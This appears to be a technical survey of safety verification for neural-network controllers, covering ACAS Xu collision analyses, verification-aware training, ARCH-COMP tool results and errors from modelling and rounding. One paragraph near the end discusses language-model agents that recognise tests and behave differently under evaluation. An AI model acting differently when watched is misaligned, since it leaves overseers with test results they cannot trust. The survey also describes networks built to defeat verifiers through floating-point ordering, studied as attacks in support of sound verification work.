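ACAS Xu is a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, explain that the original design looks up its advice in tables that take up over two gigabytes, which is too much for older aircraft computers. Engineers therefore trained 45 neural networks, which take up about three megabytes in total, to imitate the tables. Each network has six layers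 of 50 neurons. Once a second, the system selects a network based on its previous advice and on how soon the aircraft will lose vertical separation. The network then advises no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the closed loop, whereas much of the research on these networks checks single decisions, such as whether a network orders a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the protected aircraft follows all advice immediately. The aircraft start more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the system's range. The system fails if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. The protected aircraft flies at 100 to 1,200 feet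 per second and the intruder at up to 1,200.

Most reachability tools start from the initial set and move forwards in time. Bak and Tran start from the unsafe set and work backwards, so their program examines only states that can lead to a collision:

1. Divide the unsafe set into about 1.27 million pieces by position, heading, speed, latest advice and type of encounter.
2. For each piece, compute the states that lead into it one second later under that advice. The motion is linear while the turn rate is fixed, so this set is exact.
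3. Keep only the states where a network would actually give that advice.
4. Repeat from the remaining states until none are left or an allowed start is among them.

The third step would normally require bounds on the network's outputs. Bak and Tran avoid this by rounding the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before they enter the network. Each set then contains a finite number of inputs, and the program can run the network on all of them.

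If the search reaches an allowed start, the program simulates the original networks from that start, without rounding. A collision in this simulation proves that the original system is unsafe. If no collision occurs, the program makes the grid finer and searches again.

With a coarse grid, the search usually found a real collision in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. In one case, a fast intruder approaches from behind while the protected aircraft is already moving out of its path, and the system turns the aircraft back. Developers often evaluate such systems by comparing the number of near-collisions in many simulations with and without the system. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well in this comparison and still cause collisions that wouldn't have happened without it.

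Another collision takes 159 seconds to develop, with the intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180° to 180°. The two angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

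### Random simulations of the same encounters

Bak and Tran also ran random simulations under the same assumptions, with starting distances of up to 63,160 feet. They drew headings and speeds uniformly from the permitted ranges. For level flight they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations, and they ran another 100 batches for encounters with changing altitude. The speeds below are in feet per second:

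| | Level flight | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Collisions in all 150 million runs | 1,707 | 7 |
| Estimated failure probability | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Fastest protected aircraft in a simulated collision | 452 | 343 |
| Fastest protected aircraft in a collision from the backward search | 882 | 964 |

Collisions were much rarer with changing altitude because the aircraft must also be at the same altitude when their paths cross. Most simulated collisions involved a fast intruder and a slow protected aircraft. In level flight, the slowest intruder in any simulated collision flew at 928 feet per second, compared with 390 in the case from the backward search.

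The 100 batches with changing altitude produced seven collisions, so at least 93 of them contained none. A tester who ran one of those 93 batches could report, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 3/1,500,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. That bound is correct, and it is about 43 times the estimate from all 150 million runs. But a batch without collisions does not prove that the system is safe, since the backward search found real collisions in such encounters.

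In level flight, none of the 150 million simulation runs produced a collision in which the protected aircraft was flying faster than 452 feet per second. By the zero-failure rule for extreme values, the chance of such a collision in a new run is at most 2 × 10⁻⁸, at 95% confidence. The backward search proves that these collisions are possible but does not measure how often they occur.

These probabilities apply only to uniformly drawn encounters. An earlier evaluation, also with 1.5 million simulations, used realistic distributions of aircraft manoeuvres and included sensor noise. According to Bak and Tran, it put the probability of a near-collision at about 10⁻⁴. That is roughly nine times the level-flight figure, but the results do not conflict because they concern different distributions. The earlier result is also harder to interpret because a collision could come from the sensor noise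 or from the system's advice. The collisions in Bak and Tran's analysis occur even with perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns.

### What the backward search proved safe

Many of the collisions involved a slow protected aircraft, so Bak and Tran tried restricting its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The search then checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path from an allowed start to a collision. When they tried speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a real collision at 964.

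The proof covers the system with rounded inputs but not the original networks, which may output different advice for states between the grid points. Developers could make the proof apply in practice by building the rounding into the aircraft's software.

The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at more than 1,000 feet per second can pass through the whole 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that the method could cover the time between checks by enlarging the sets, but their proof does not include this.

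### The same networks analysed forwards

Clavière and colleagues had already tried to prove the ACAS Xu networks safe by working forwards from the initial set. They simplified the problem by fixing the speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second, considering only level flight, and starting each encounter with the aircraft 8,000 feet apart. The horizon was 20 seconds. Unlike Bak and Tran's proof, their analysis covers every moment between control steps.

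The possible starting positions of the intruder form a circle around the protected aircraft. A single box around this circle would also contain its centre, where the aircraft have already collided. Clavière and colleagues therefore cut the circle into 629 arcs and the possible headings into 316 ranges, which gave 198,764 boxes. If the program could not prove a box safe, it cut the box into eight parts and tried again, up to twice.

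After about 12 days, the program had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starts and had not determined whether the other 9.7% were safe. Unproved starts were most common when the intruder approached from the front left or front right, where the proof covered only about 75% of starts. Bak and Tran's collisions do not show whether the unproved starts include real failures, because the aircraft in their encounters began much further apart. Clavière and colleagues suggest searching the unproved starts for failures, or switching to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins from one of them.

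Bak and Tran also compared their method with a forward analysis of a simpler horizontal system with smaller networks and fixed speeds. That analysis took 227 processor-hours and used 74 million pieces. At the same speeds, the backward search proved the larger networks safe in 60.6 seconds, or at most about 2.2 processor-hours on their server. The backward search is faster partly because rounding removes the need to bound the networks. However, the forward method can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and slow pilots, which Bak and Tran excluded.

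*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) studies a related system that advises aircraft to climb or descend. Its method checks a network's advice against rules that keep the aircraft safe indefinitely, so it doesn't need to follow the aircraft through time. It took between 47 and 300 seconds to verify a network or list all its counterexamples.

### Policies trained to be verifiable

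The ACAS Xu networks were trained to imitate tables, without regard to how easy they would be to verify. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) trained policies with verification in mind and compared them with policies from five standard safe reinforcement learning methods. The tasks were to keep a car in its lane, steer a vehicle around moving obstacles, and fly drones past obstacles in two or three dimensions.

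Two of their measures are easy to confuse. The first is the share of starting states from which the verifier can prove safety for a chosen number of steps. The second is the largest number of steps for which it can prove safety from every starting state. One difficult region can keep the second measure very low even if the first is close to 100%.

Wu and colleagues also simulated each policy from ten million sampled starts. The systems have no random disturbances, so each start either fails or does not. These are some of their results, where VSRL is their own method and the other abbreviations are standard methods. The first and third columns of results use a horizon of 80 steps for lane following, 50 for the two-dimensional drone and 15 for the three-dimensional one:

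| Task | Method | Starts proved safe | Steps proved from every start | Sampled starts safe | Sampled starts safe for 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | RESPO | 99.8% | 7 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Lane following | VSRL | 100% | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | MBPPO | 58.9% | 9 | 99.9% | 84.5% |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | VSRL | 100% | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | PPO-Lag | 0.0% | 3 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
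| 2D drone, moving obstacles | VSRL | 100% | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 3D drone | CAP | 0.0% | 4 | 63.6% | 59.2% |
| 3D drone | MBPPO | 41.1% | 1 | 75.4% | 73.1% |
| 3D drone | PPO-PID | 0.0% | 3 | 89.4% | 88.3% |
| 3D drone | VSRL | 100% | 15 | 100% | 100% |

In lane following, all five standard policies were safe from over 99.9% of the sampled starts for the full 500 steps, but the verifier could prove them safe from every start for only seven or eight steps. Loose bounds explain at most part of this gap. Wu and colleagues truncated percentages instead of rounding up, so a reported 99.9% means that between one and 10,000 of the ten million samples failed. These failures occurred within the first 80 steps, so no sound method could have proved any of the standard policies safe from every start for 80 steps.

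For the two-dimensional drone with moving obstacles, by contrast, the PPO-Lag policy was safe from at least 99.6% of sampled starts for 50 steps, but the verifier could prove this for fewer than 0.1% of them. For nearly all starts, the verifier therefore returned "unknown" because its bounds were loose, not because the policy failed.

On the three-dimensional drone, the two verification measures ranked MBPPO and CAP differently. MBPPO was proven safe for 15 steps from 41.1% of starts, but for only one step from all of them. CAP had almost no 15-step proofs, but was proven safe for four steps from every start. Neither measure indicates which policy is safer over a whole flight. CAP had the longest proof of the five standard methods, yet it failed from over 40% of sampled starts. PPO-PID, the safest of the five in simulation, still failed from almost 12%.

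A short simulation can also miss later failures. With fixed obstacles, the MBPPO policy for the two-dimensional drone was safe for 50 steps from over 99.9% of starts, but for 500 steps from only 84.5%. About 15% of starts therefore led to a first failure after step 50.

### How the training works

Wu and colleagues start from a policy trained with an ordinary safe-learning method. They then use alpha-beta-CROWN to compute boxes containing the states the policy can reach, and penalise the policy during training if a box overlaps the unsafe set. They first train for a proof of safety over one step, then over two, and so on. They also store regions that came close to failure at earlier steps and keep training on them, because a change that helps at step 30 could otherwise undo the proof for step 10.

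Computing bounds for many steps at once takes too much memory, so the program divides the horizon into intervals and passes a box from one to the next. For lane following with 20 steps, this reduced the time for a fixed amount of training from 186 seconds to 25.

If some starting states remain unproved, the program groups them by the kind of failure and trains a separate copy of the policy for each group. The system chooses the appropriate copy at the beginning of each run. Lane following needed one policy, and the two-dimensional drone with fixed obstacles needed four. For the three-dimensional drone, 15-step proofs covered 74.7% of starting states with a single policy and 100% with additional policies.

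In lane following, the policy trained for verification earned an average reward of 214, compared with 320 to 383 for the standard policies. The reward measures how close the car stays to the centre of the lane and to its target speed. The gap was much smaller in the other tasks, and the policy trained for verification earned the highest reward in the task with moving obstacles on the ground. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* reports a similar trade-off for a quadrotor and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Across 1,000 random initial sets, training with reachability bounds made the computed sets much tighter but slightly reduced performance.

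The drone proofs by Wu and colleagues cover 15 steps of 0.02 seconds each, or 0.3 seconds of a ten-second, 500-step flight. The evidence for the rest of the flight comes from simulation. None of the ten million sampled starts failed, so at most 3 × 10⁻⁷ of starts lead to failure within ten seconds, at 95% confidence.

The proofs are also about simplified models. To make verification possible, Wu and colleagues replaced the equations of motion with ReLU networks with two layers of six to 16 neurons.

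### Sound tools and a statistical tool in competition

Developers of verification tools for neural controllers have compared their tools every year since 2019 in a competition called ARCH-COMP. Three tools took part in the first year, and on average each verified fewer than two of the five benchmarks. By 2024 there were five tools and 12 benchmarks, some with several controllers or starting conditions. According to Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, that was the first year with a statistical tool, GoTube, which encloses sampled runs in a series of balls. The other four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and NNV, compute sound over-approximations.

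GoTube reached a verdict on every benchmark except spacecraft docking, where it succeeded only after the radius of the initial set was halved. Most of its calculations took less than ten seconds. Each sound tool left some problems unsolved. For example, CORA could not verify a double pendulum, the docking spacecraft or one of two navigation policies, and NNV returned "unknown" for eight cases.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call GoTube's results impressive but warn that the comparison may not be fair, because GoTube used a confidence level of only 90%. In 16 cases, GoTube's verdict was that the controller meets its requirement. At this confidence level, one or two of the 16 enclosures could be wrong, though a wrong enclosure can still lead to a correct verdict. At least one sound tool proved the same result that year in 15 of the cases, including the smaller docking problem, but none did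 for the cartpole with its full initial set.

The cartpole is difficult for sound tools because its policy acts every 0.02 seconds, which adds up to 500 control steps over the ten-second requirement. GoTube does not pass an over-approximation from step to step, so excess width does not build up.

### Results in 2026

The 2026 competition used the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025, with CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax, an interval-based tool. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, found almost no change since 2025 in which problems the tools could solve, although JuliaReach had become several times faster on some of them. The table gives the time in seconds for each successful verification of the hardest benchmarks. GoTube's results are from 2024, so the times are only roughly comparable:

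| Benchmark | GoTube, 90% confidence | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, robust training | 5.0 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Navigation, standard training | 5.0 | 412 | 135 | unknown |
| Double pendulum, less robust policy | 5.7 | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 7.9 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Cartpole | 40 | smaller initial set only | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | smaller initial set only | unknown | no result | smaller initial set only |

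In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to drive past a square obstacle. The developers trained two policies of the same size for this task. They trained the standard policy on individual states and the robust one on whole sets of states, so that small changes in the state would affect its actions less. CORA verified the robust policy in about two seconds but took 412 seconds for the standard one, which it could verify only by repeatedly splitting the initial set. CROWN-Reach needed 25 subsets for the robust policy and 640 for the standard one. GoTube took five seconds for either policy. Robust training therefore helps sound tools much more than it helps a sampling method.

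For the quadrotor, the result depended mainly on the tool. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its policy has to bring it to a given height within five seconds. CORA verified this in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 subsets and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could verify the policy only for a much smaller initial set, in which the range of each of the six uncertain variables was a hundredth of its original width and the volume was 10⁻¹² of the original.

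CORA verified the cartpole after each starting range was reduced to 40% of its width. The cartpole has four state variables, so the proof covers only about 2.6% of the original set of starting states, by volume.

In the competition's docking task, the spacecraft must keep its speed below 0.2 plus 0.002054 times its distance from the target throughout a 40-second approach. No tool in the competition has proved this requirement for the full initial set, although simulations look stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement's nonlinearity, since the motion and the policy are relatively simple. Jafarpour and colleagues reported a fast interval proof for a docking task in 2023, but the competition's version remains unproved.

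Some starting states are also very close to the unsafe set. The fastest allowed start has a speed of 0.396, and the speed limit at the closest allowed position is 0.403, so a box that overestimates the speed by 2% touches the unsafe set. JuliaReach verified the requirement for all starting positions when it halved the range of starting velocities, which lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198.

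### Unsafe controllers in the competition

Simulation was most useful for the controllers that violate their requirements. CORA first simulates random runs and attempts a proof only if none fails. If a run fails, CORA encloses it in a small reachable set to check that the failure is not a numerical error. In 2026, CORA found violations in seven cases this way: the airplane, one double pendulum and five versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance problem. Each collision-avoidance case took less than a tenth of a second.

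JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds to find that one double-pendulum policy violates its requirement, by starting from the largest allowed value of every variable. It took almost 14 minutes to prove that the other policy meets its requirement. The policy that fails is labelled "more robust", but its requirement is also stricter.

Some of the "verified" results in the collision-avoidance problem cover only part of the requirement. The pilot can respond to most advice with any of three accelerations, and the requirement has to hold for every sequence of choices. To simplify the problem, the tools modeled only a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration, or one who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together at that moment. The second assumption can still miss the worst case, because a different choice now could lead to worse advice later.

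The tools can also reach opposite verdicts if they model the control loop differently, as happened with a single pendulum in 2026.

### Size of the controllers

No controller in the 2026 competition has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The airplane controller has the most inputs, 12, and the most outputs, six. These limits are the same as in 2024. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifiers can handle larger networks in isolation.

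The backward search for ACAS Xu does not depend on the size or design of the network, because it only runs the network on rounded inputs. It is limited by the number of rounded states, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Bak and Tran could handle five rounded variables, but a policy that receives camera images would have far too many possible inputs.

Simulation has neither limit, as Sinha and colleagues' tests of camera-based racing policies showed.

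## Errors in the model, the test distribution and the arithmetic

A safety proof and a failure estimate for the same policy usually rely on the same model equations, so an error in those equations can invalidate both. A change in how often each starting state or disturbance occurs invalidates only the estimate, as long as they all stay within the sets the proof covers. Rounding errors are mainly a risk to the proof.

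### A verified racing car that crashed

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) compares proofs with the behaviour of a small physical race car that drives through hallways with right-angled turns. The car's only sensor is a LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest surface along many laser rays. A neural policy turns these distances into steering commands, while the throttle stays constant.

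The verification tool Verisig proved that a car controlled by a neural network never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during a seven-second run that includes one turn. The proof covers a 20-centimetre range of starting positions. A full LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays, but Verisig could handle only about 40. The network accounted for roughly a tenth of the computation. Most of the rest came from the model of the car and its LiDAR, because a ray may hit any of several walls and the tool must follow each possibility separately.

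Verisig proved seven of the 12 policies with 21 rays safe. Each policy then drove the real car ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times in the unmodified hallway:

| Policies | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Seven proved safe | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| Five not proved safe | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

The policies proved safe crashed in 29 of their 140 runs, but would not have crashed at all if the model had been right. Two of these policies caused 18 of the 23 crashes in the unmodified hallway, where one had no safe runs and the other had two. When the reflective surfaces were covered, policies without a proof did as well as those with one, so having a proof did not predict which policies would crash, although Ivanov and colleagues describe the proofs as strongly correlated with safe driving in that setting.

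The proof did not predict the crashes because its LiDAR model assumes that every ray returns the exact distance to a wall. A real ray can bounce off a reflective surface, which gives the car a reading as if there were no obstacle in that direction. When the researchers removed five rays near the turn in simulation, the simulated car crashed too. The policy with no safe runs in the unmodified hallway was safe in 24% of these simulations, and one with nine safe runs out of ten was safe in 75%. Simulations with the original LiDAR model would not have revealed the problem either.

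Adding a known fault to a simulator is often easy, but a proof has to cover every allowed pattern of missing rays. A policy that meets this requirement may not exist yet, and Ivanov and colleagues could not train one with the learning methods they tried. If the errors are small and have a known limit, one can enlarge W or the unsafe set, as described in the discussion of long horizons. ReCORS measures prediction errors from real runs. Physical tests avoid model error altogether, but usually only a few are run. From nine safe runs out of ten, one can conclude only that the crash probability is at most 39%, at 95% confidence.

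A proof and a simulation sometimes describe different systems by accident. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car on a single-lane highway avoids collisions for a trip of any length. In doing so, they found inconsistencies between the written specification and the simulator that came with it. When they tried to fix these, they found numerous counterexamples that pointed to problems in the simulator. Checking a proof's assumptions against the simulator can reveal modelling errors before anyone builds the system.

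### When the policy acts

Two analyses of the same equations of motion and the same network can reach opposite verdicts because they make different assumptions about timing. In the single-pendulum benchmark of the 2026 competition, the policy reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its action until the next reading. The pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it does.

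The fourth tool, immrax, supports only policies that adjust their action continuously. Sasaki and colleagues report that, with such a policy, a simulated run from the upper corner of the initial set had not reached the allowed range after half a second. This is a real violation for a continuously acting policy, but it does not contradict the three proofs.

A system with one variable shows how this can happen. Suppose that dx/dt = u and the policy is u = −10x. If the policy acts continuously, x shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, every 0.05 seconds. If it holds each action for 0.05 seconds, the new state is

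x − 0.05 × 10x = 0.5x.

The held action brings x to zero faster because it doesn't weaken as x shrinks. But if the policy holds each action for 0.25 seconds, the new state is x − 2.5x = −1.5x, so it overshoots zero by more each time and the magnitude of x grows without limit.

Assuming continuous control can therefore produce a false alarm or a proof of safety for a policy that fails in practice. A simulation with the wrong timing has the same problem. Modeling the real update period and the held action avoids these errors. If the period varies, a verifier can treat it as a disturbance. For example, with periods between 0.04 and 0.06 seconds, each update multiplies x by a number between 0.4 and 0.6.

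### Errors in what the policy sees

A policy often acts on an estimate of the state. If that estimate is x + e, with known limits on the error e, a verifier can treat e as another disturbance. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, do this by working backwards from the end of the horizon. In discrete steps, the calculation is

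V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and the lowest V(x′, t+1) over all allowed errors e.

Here l(x) is the distance from x to the unsafe set, and x′ is the next state when the policy acts on x + e. At the final step, V equals l. A state is safe if V is positive, because even the worst sequence of errors then keeps the system some distance from the unsafe set.

They solve a continuous-time version on a grid of states, which avoids drawing a new box at every step. In a test with a small rover, the set of starting states that NNV could not prove safe had 1.9 times the volume of theirs for a horizon of 0.5 seconds, and 3.2 times for 2.5 seconds. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and these examples had only three. The numerical solution also introduces approximation error.

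In the first case study, a network estimates an aircraft's position and heading from images of the runway, and a simple rule steers the aircraft along the centreline. The aircraft moves at five metres per second and fails if it strays ten metres from the centreline within 20 seconds. The researchers measured the network's errors on simulated images and set limits on the error e that covered a chosen share of these measurements. They could prove safety for shares up to 99.68%. At 99.7%, the worst errors within the limits could push the aircraft off the runway, although other settings of the steering rule were still safe.

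The 99.68% figure applies to individual images, not complete runs. If the camera supplied ten images a second with independent errors, the chance that at least one of the 200 errors in 20 seconds exceeded its limit would be about 47%. The proof alone would then show only that the failure probability is no higher than that. The true probability would probably be far lower, since one large error rarely pushes an aircraft off a runway.

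The second case study concerns a rover that drives in the dark. Its position error grows by up to 0.1 metres in each direction for every second since it last used its headlights. Lin and colleagues compared their calculation with 10,000 random simulations from every state on the grid. For a conventional controller whose actions they could enumerate, the simulations missed many unsafe states, although the estimates had settled after about a tenth of the runs. Random errors tend to cancel, so the simulations rarely produced the dangerous sequences, which push the rover in a consistent direction. The researchers also used the proof to decide when the rover must switch on its headlights, so that it stayed safe without keeping them on all the time.

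### Statistical limits on perception errors

For most cameras, nobody knows a strict bound on the perception error. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) estimate a bound from sample runs and use it in an ordinary reachability calculation. Their bounds depend on the state, because camera images may blur at high speed and LiDAR rays may reflect only at certain angles.

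Suppose that the error limits may fail in at most 5% of runs, and the program divides the state space into five regions:

1. In each sample run, record the largest perception error that occurs in each region.
2. Use conformal prediction to find a limit for each region that a new run exceeds there with probability at most 1%.
3. Compute reachable sets that allow for every error within these limits.

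A new run exceeds at least one of the five limits with probability at most 5%. If it exceeds none, it must stay in the reachable sets, so these contain the entire run with probability at least 95%. Dividing the 5% among 50 time steps instead would leave only 0.1% for each and require many more sample runs. The program chooses the regions using a search that favours tight limits early in the run and in frequently visited states.

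The researchers tested this on a car that must climb a hill using camera images and on a racing car with LiDAR. In both cases, the reachable sets were significantly smaller than with the time-weighted limits that Matthew Cleaveland and colleagues proposed. The guarantee combines a worst-case calculation for the motion with a statistical one for the sensor, so it holds only if the equation of motion is correct and the sensor errors follow the same distribution as in the sample.

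Another approach replaces the camera with a network that generates an image for each state. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) train this network so that its images lead the policy to nearly the same actions as real ones. The computed ranges for the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with an older image generator that also takes random noise as input. On the cartpole, a better way of splitting the initial set reduced the unproved part from 21.88% to 8.18%. These proofs apply to the loop with generated images. Extending them to the real camera requires a limit on how much the policy's actions differ between real and generated images.

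### A shift in the distribution

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, allow the real distribution to differ from the simulated one by at most a chosen distance τ. In their experiments this is the total variation distance, the largest amount by which the probability of any event can differ between the two. For direct sampling, this means

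real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + τ.

If τ is 1%, the 0.3% bound from a thousand failure-free simulated runs becomes 1.3% for the real system. More simulations can reduce the 0.3%, but not the 1%.

Their method encloses entire runs. A neural network learns to predict a run from its starting state, and a reachability tool computes a set that contains all the network's predictions. The method then enlarges this set by an error bound from conformal prediction. For the enlarged set to contain a share 1 − ε of real runs, the bound must hold for a share 1 − ε + τ of simulated ones.

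One experiment used a simulated unstable oscillator, with a second simulation with stronger noise as the "real" system. The target was 77% and τ was 22.5%, so the limit had to cover 99.5% of runs from the first simulation. With 10,000 calibration runs, the program used roughly the 9,950th smallest error instead of the 7,700th, which made the guaranteed set larger. This set contained 95.91% of the "real" runs, compared with 56.52% for a set that ignored the shift. The larger set far exceeded the target because the guarantee allows for the most harmful shift of the given size, and this one was milder.

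If the actual distance exceeds τ, the guaranteed share falls by the difference. For the oscillator, a distance of 40% would leave a guarantee of 59.5%. If τ is at least as large as the allowed share of misses, ε, the method gives no finite set. A claim that at most one run in a million leaves the set therefore requires a simulator whose distribution differs from the real one by less than one in a million.

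A reachable set that is wider than necessary can hide the effect of a shift in the test distribution. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, noise with 2.2 times the original variance reduced the coverage of the uncorrected error limit to 49.64%, below the 70% target. All 10,000 test runs still stayed inside the uncorrected set because the reachability tool had already made it wider than necessary.

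The hardest part is choosing τ. Hashemi and colleagues estimated the distance from 300,000 runs, which was possible because both systems were simulations. Someone with 300,000 real runs could count the failures directly, without needing τ. In practice, τ often has to come from engineering judgement or from limits on the simulator's error at each step.

Safety evidence for language-model agents depends heavily on the assumption that tests resemble use. The agents' state includes long texts, files and websites, so there is no practical box of states to propagate, and nearly all the evidence comes from sampled runs. A sampled failure rate carries over to deployment only if the agent behaves the same way there as in tests. An agent that recognises tests may behave differently during them, and more test runs would then only give a more precise estimate of its behaviour under test. OpenAI's system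 card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. Remedies include making tests harder to distinguish from real work and monitoring samples of actual use.

### Rounding errors in the verifier

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. The calculation 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ therefore gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

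Rounding can invalidate a proof even if the mathematics is correct. If a program rounds the upper limit of a box down, the box may exclude a state that the system can reach. The standard remedy is outward rounding, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up.

Many verifiers do not control rounding this carefully. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a tool that checks whether small changes to an image can alter a network's classification. They adjusted each image's brightness until the proof only just succeeded, found the allowed change that came closest to altering the result, and then added random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the pixels. They tested 64 images with five ways of computing the same network, and in 82 of these 320 cases the network misclassified an image although MIPVerify had ruled this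 out. One fast but less accurate method accounted for 32 of the 82 errors.

CROWN's looser bounds could not prove robustness for any of the borderline handwritten digits, so they produced no false proofs there. But Jia and Rinard constructed a network for which CROWN did give a false proof. They warn against relying on a safety margin created by verifying a slightly larger range of inputs than necessary. The margin is a guarantee only if someone has proved that the rounding errors are smaller than it.

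### Rounding errors in the deployed network

Outward rounding gives correct limits for the exact mathematical result, but the deployed network rounds its own calculations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that the network's output can fall outside those limits. For example, if a neuron adds 512 ones, then adds 2²⁴ and subtracts it again, the result is exactly 512. If the processor starts with 2²⁴ instead, each added one is lost to rounding and the result is 0. A verifier that uses the first order computes the interval [512, 512], which contains the exact answer but not 0.

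The order of addition can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. Szász and colleagues built image classifiers with hidden neurons that detect differences in this order and switch the network to wrong answers. On a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, one of these networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten but 0.11% one at a time. All ten verifier configurations they tested, including several based on CROWN, failed at least two of four tests with these networks. The hardest network never switched to wrong answers in the eight environments they tried, although another order of addition could trigger the switch.

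These networks were built deliberately as attacks, and ordinary policies are unlikely to change so drastically, but a proof for a deployed policy still has to account for the arithmetic the policy runs on. One remedy is to fix the precision, rounding rule and order of operations on the device, and make the verifier follow them exactly. Another is to use integers or fixed-point numbers, which add exactly in any order as long as the total stays within range.

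If the order can vary, a standard result from numerical analysis gives a cautious limit. Adding n numbers in any order produces an error of at most about

n·u·(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is the largest relative rounding error, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. For 100 terms whose absolute values add up to 10, the limit is about 0.00006. For the neuron with 512 ones, it is about 1,000, so the widened interval includes 0 and exposes the problem. A verifier can apply such limits throughout the network and add the resulting error to the action interval U(t) at every step.

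A simulation includes the network's rounding errors if it runs the same code on the same type of hardware as the real system. Otherwise, borderline runs may end differently, as one did when Jia repeated a robot test.
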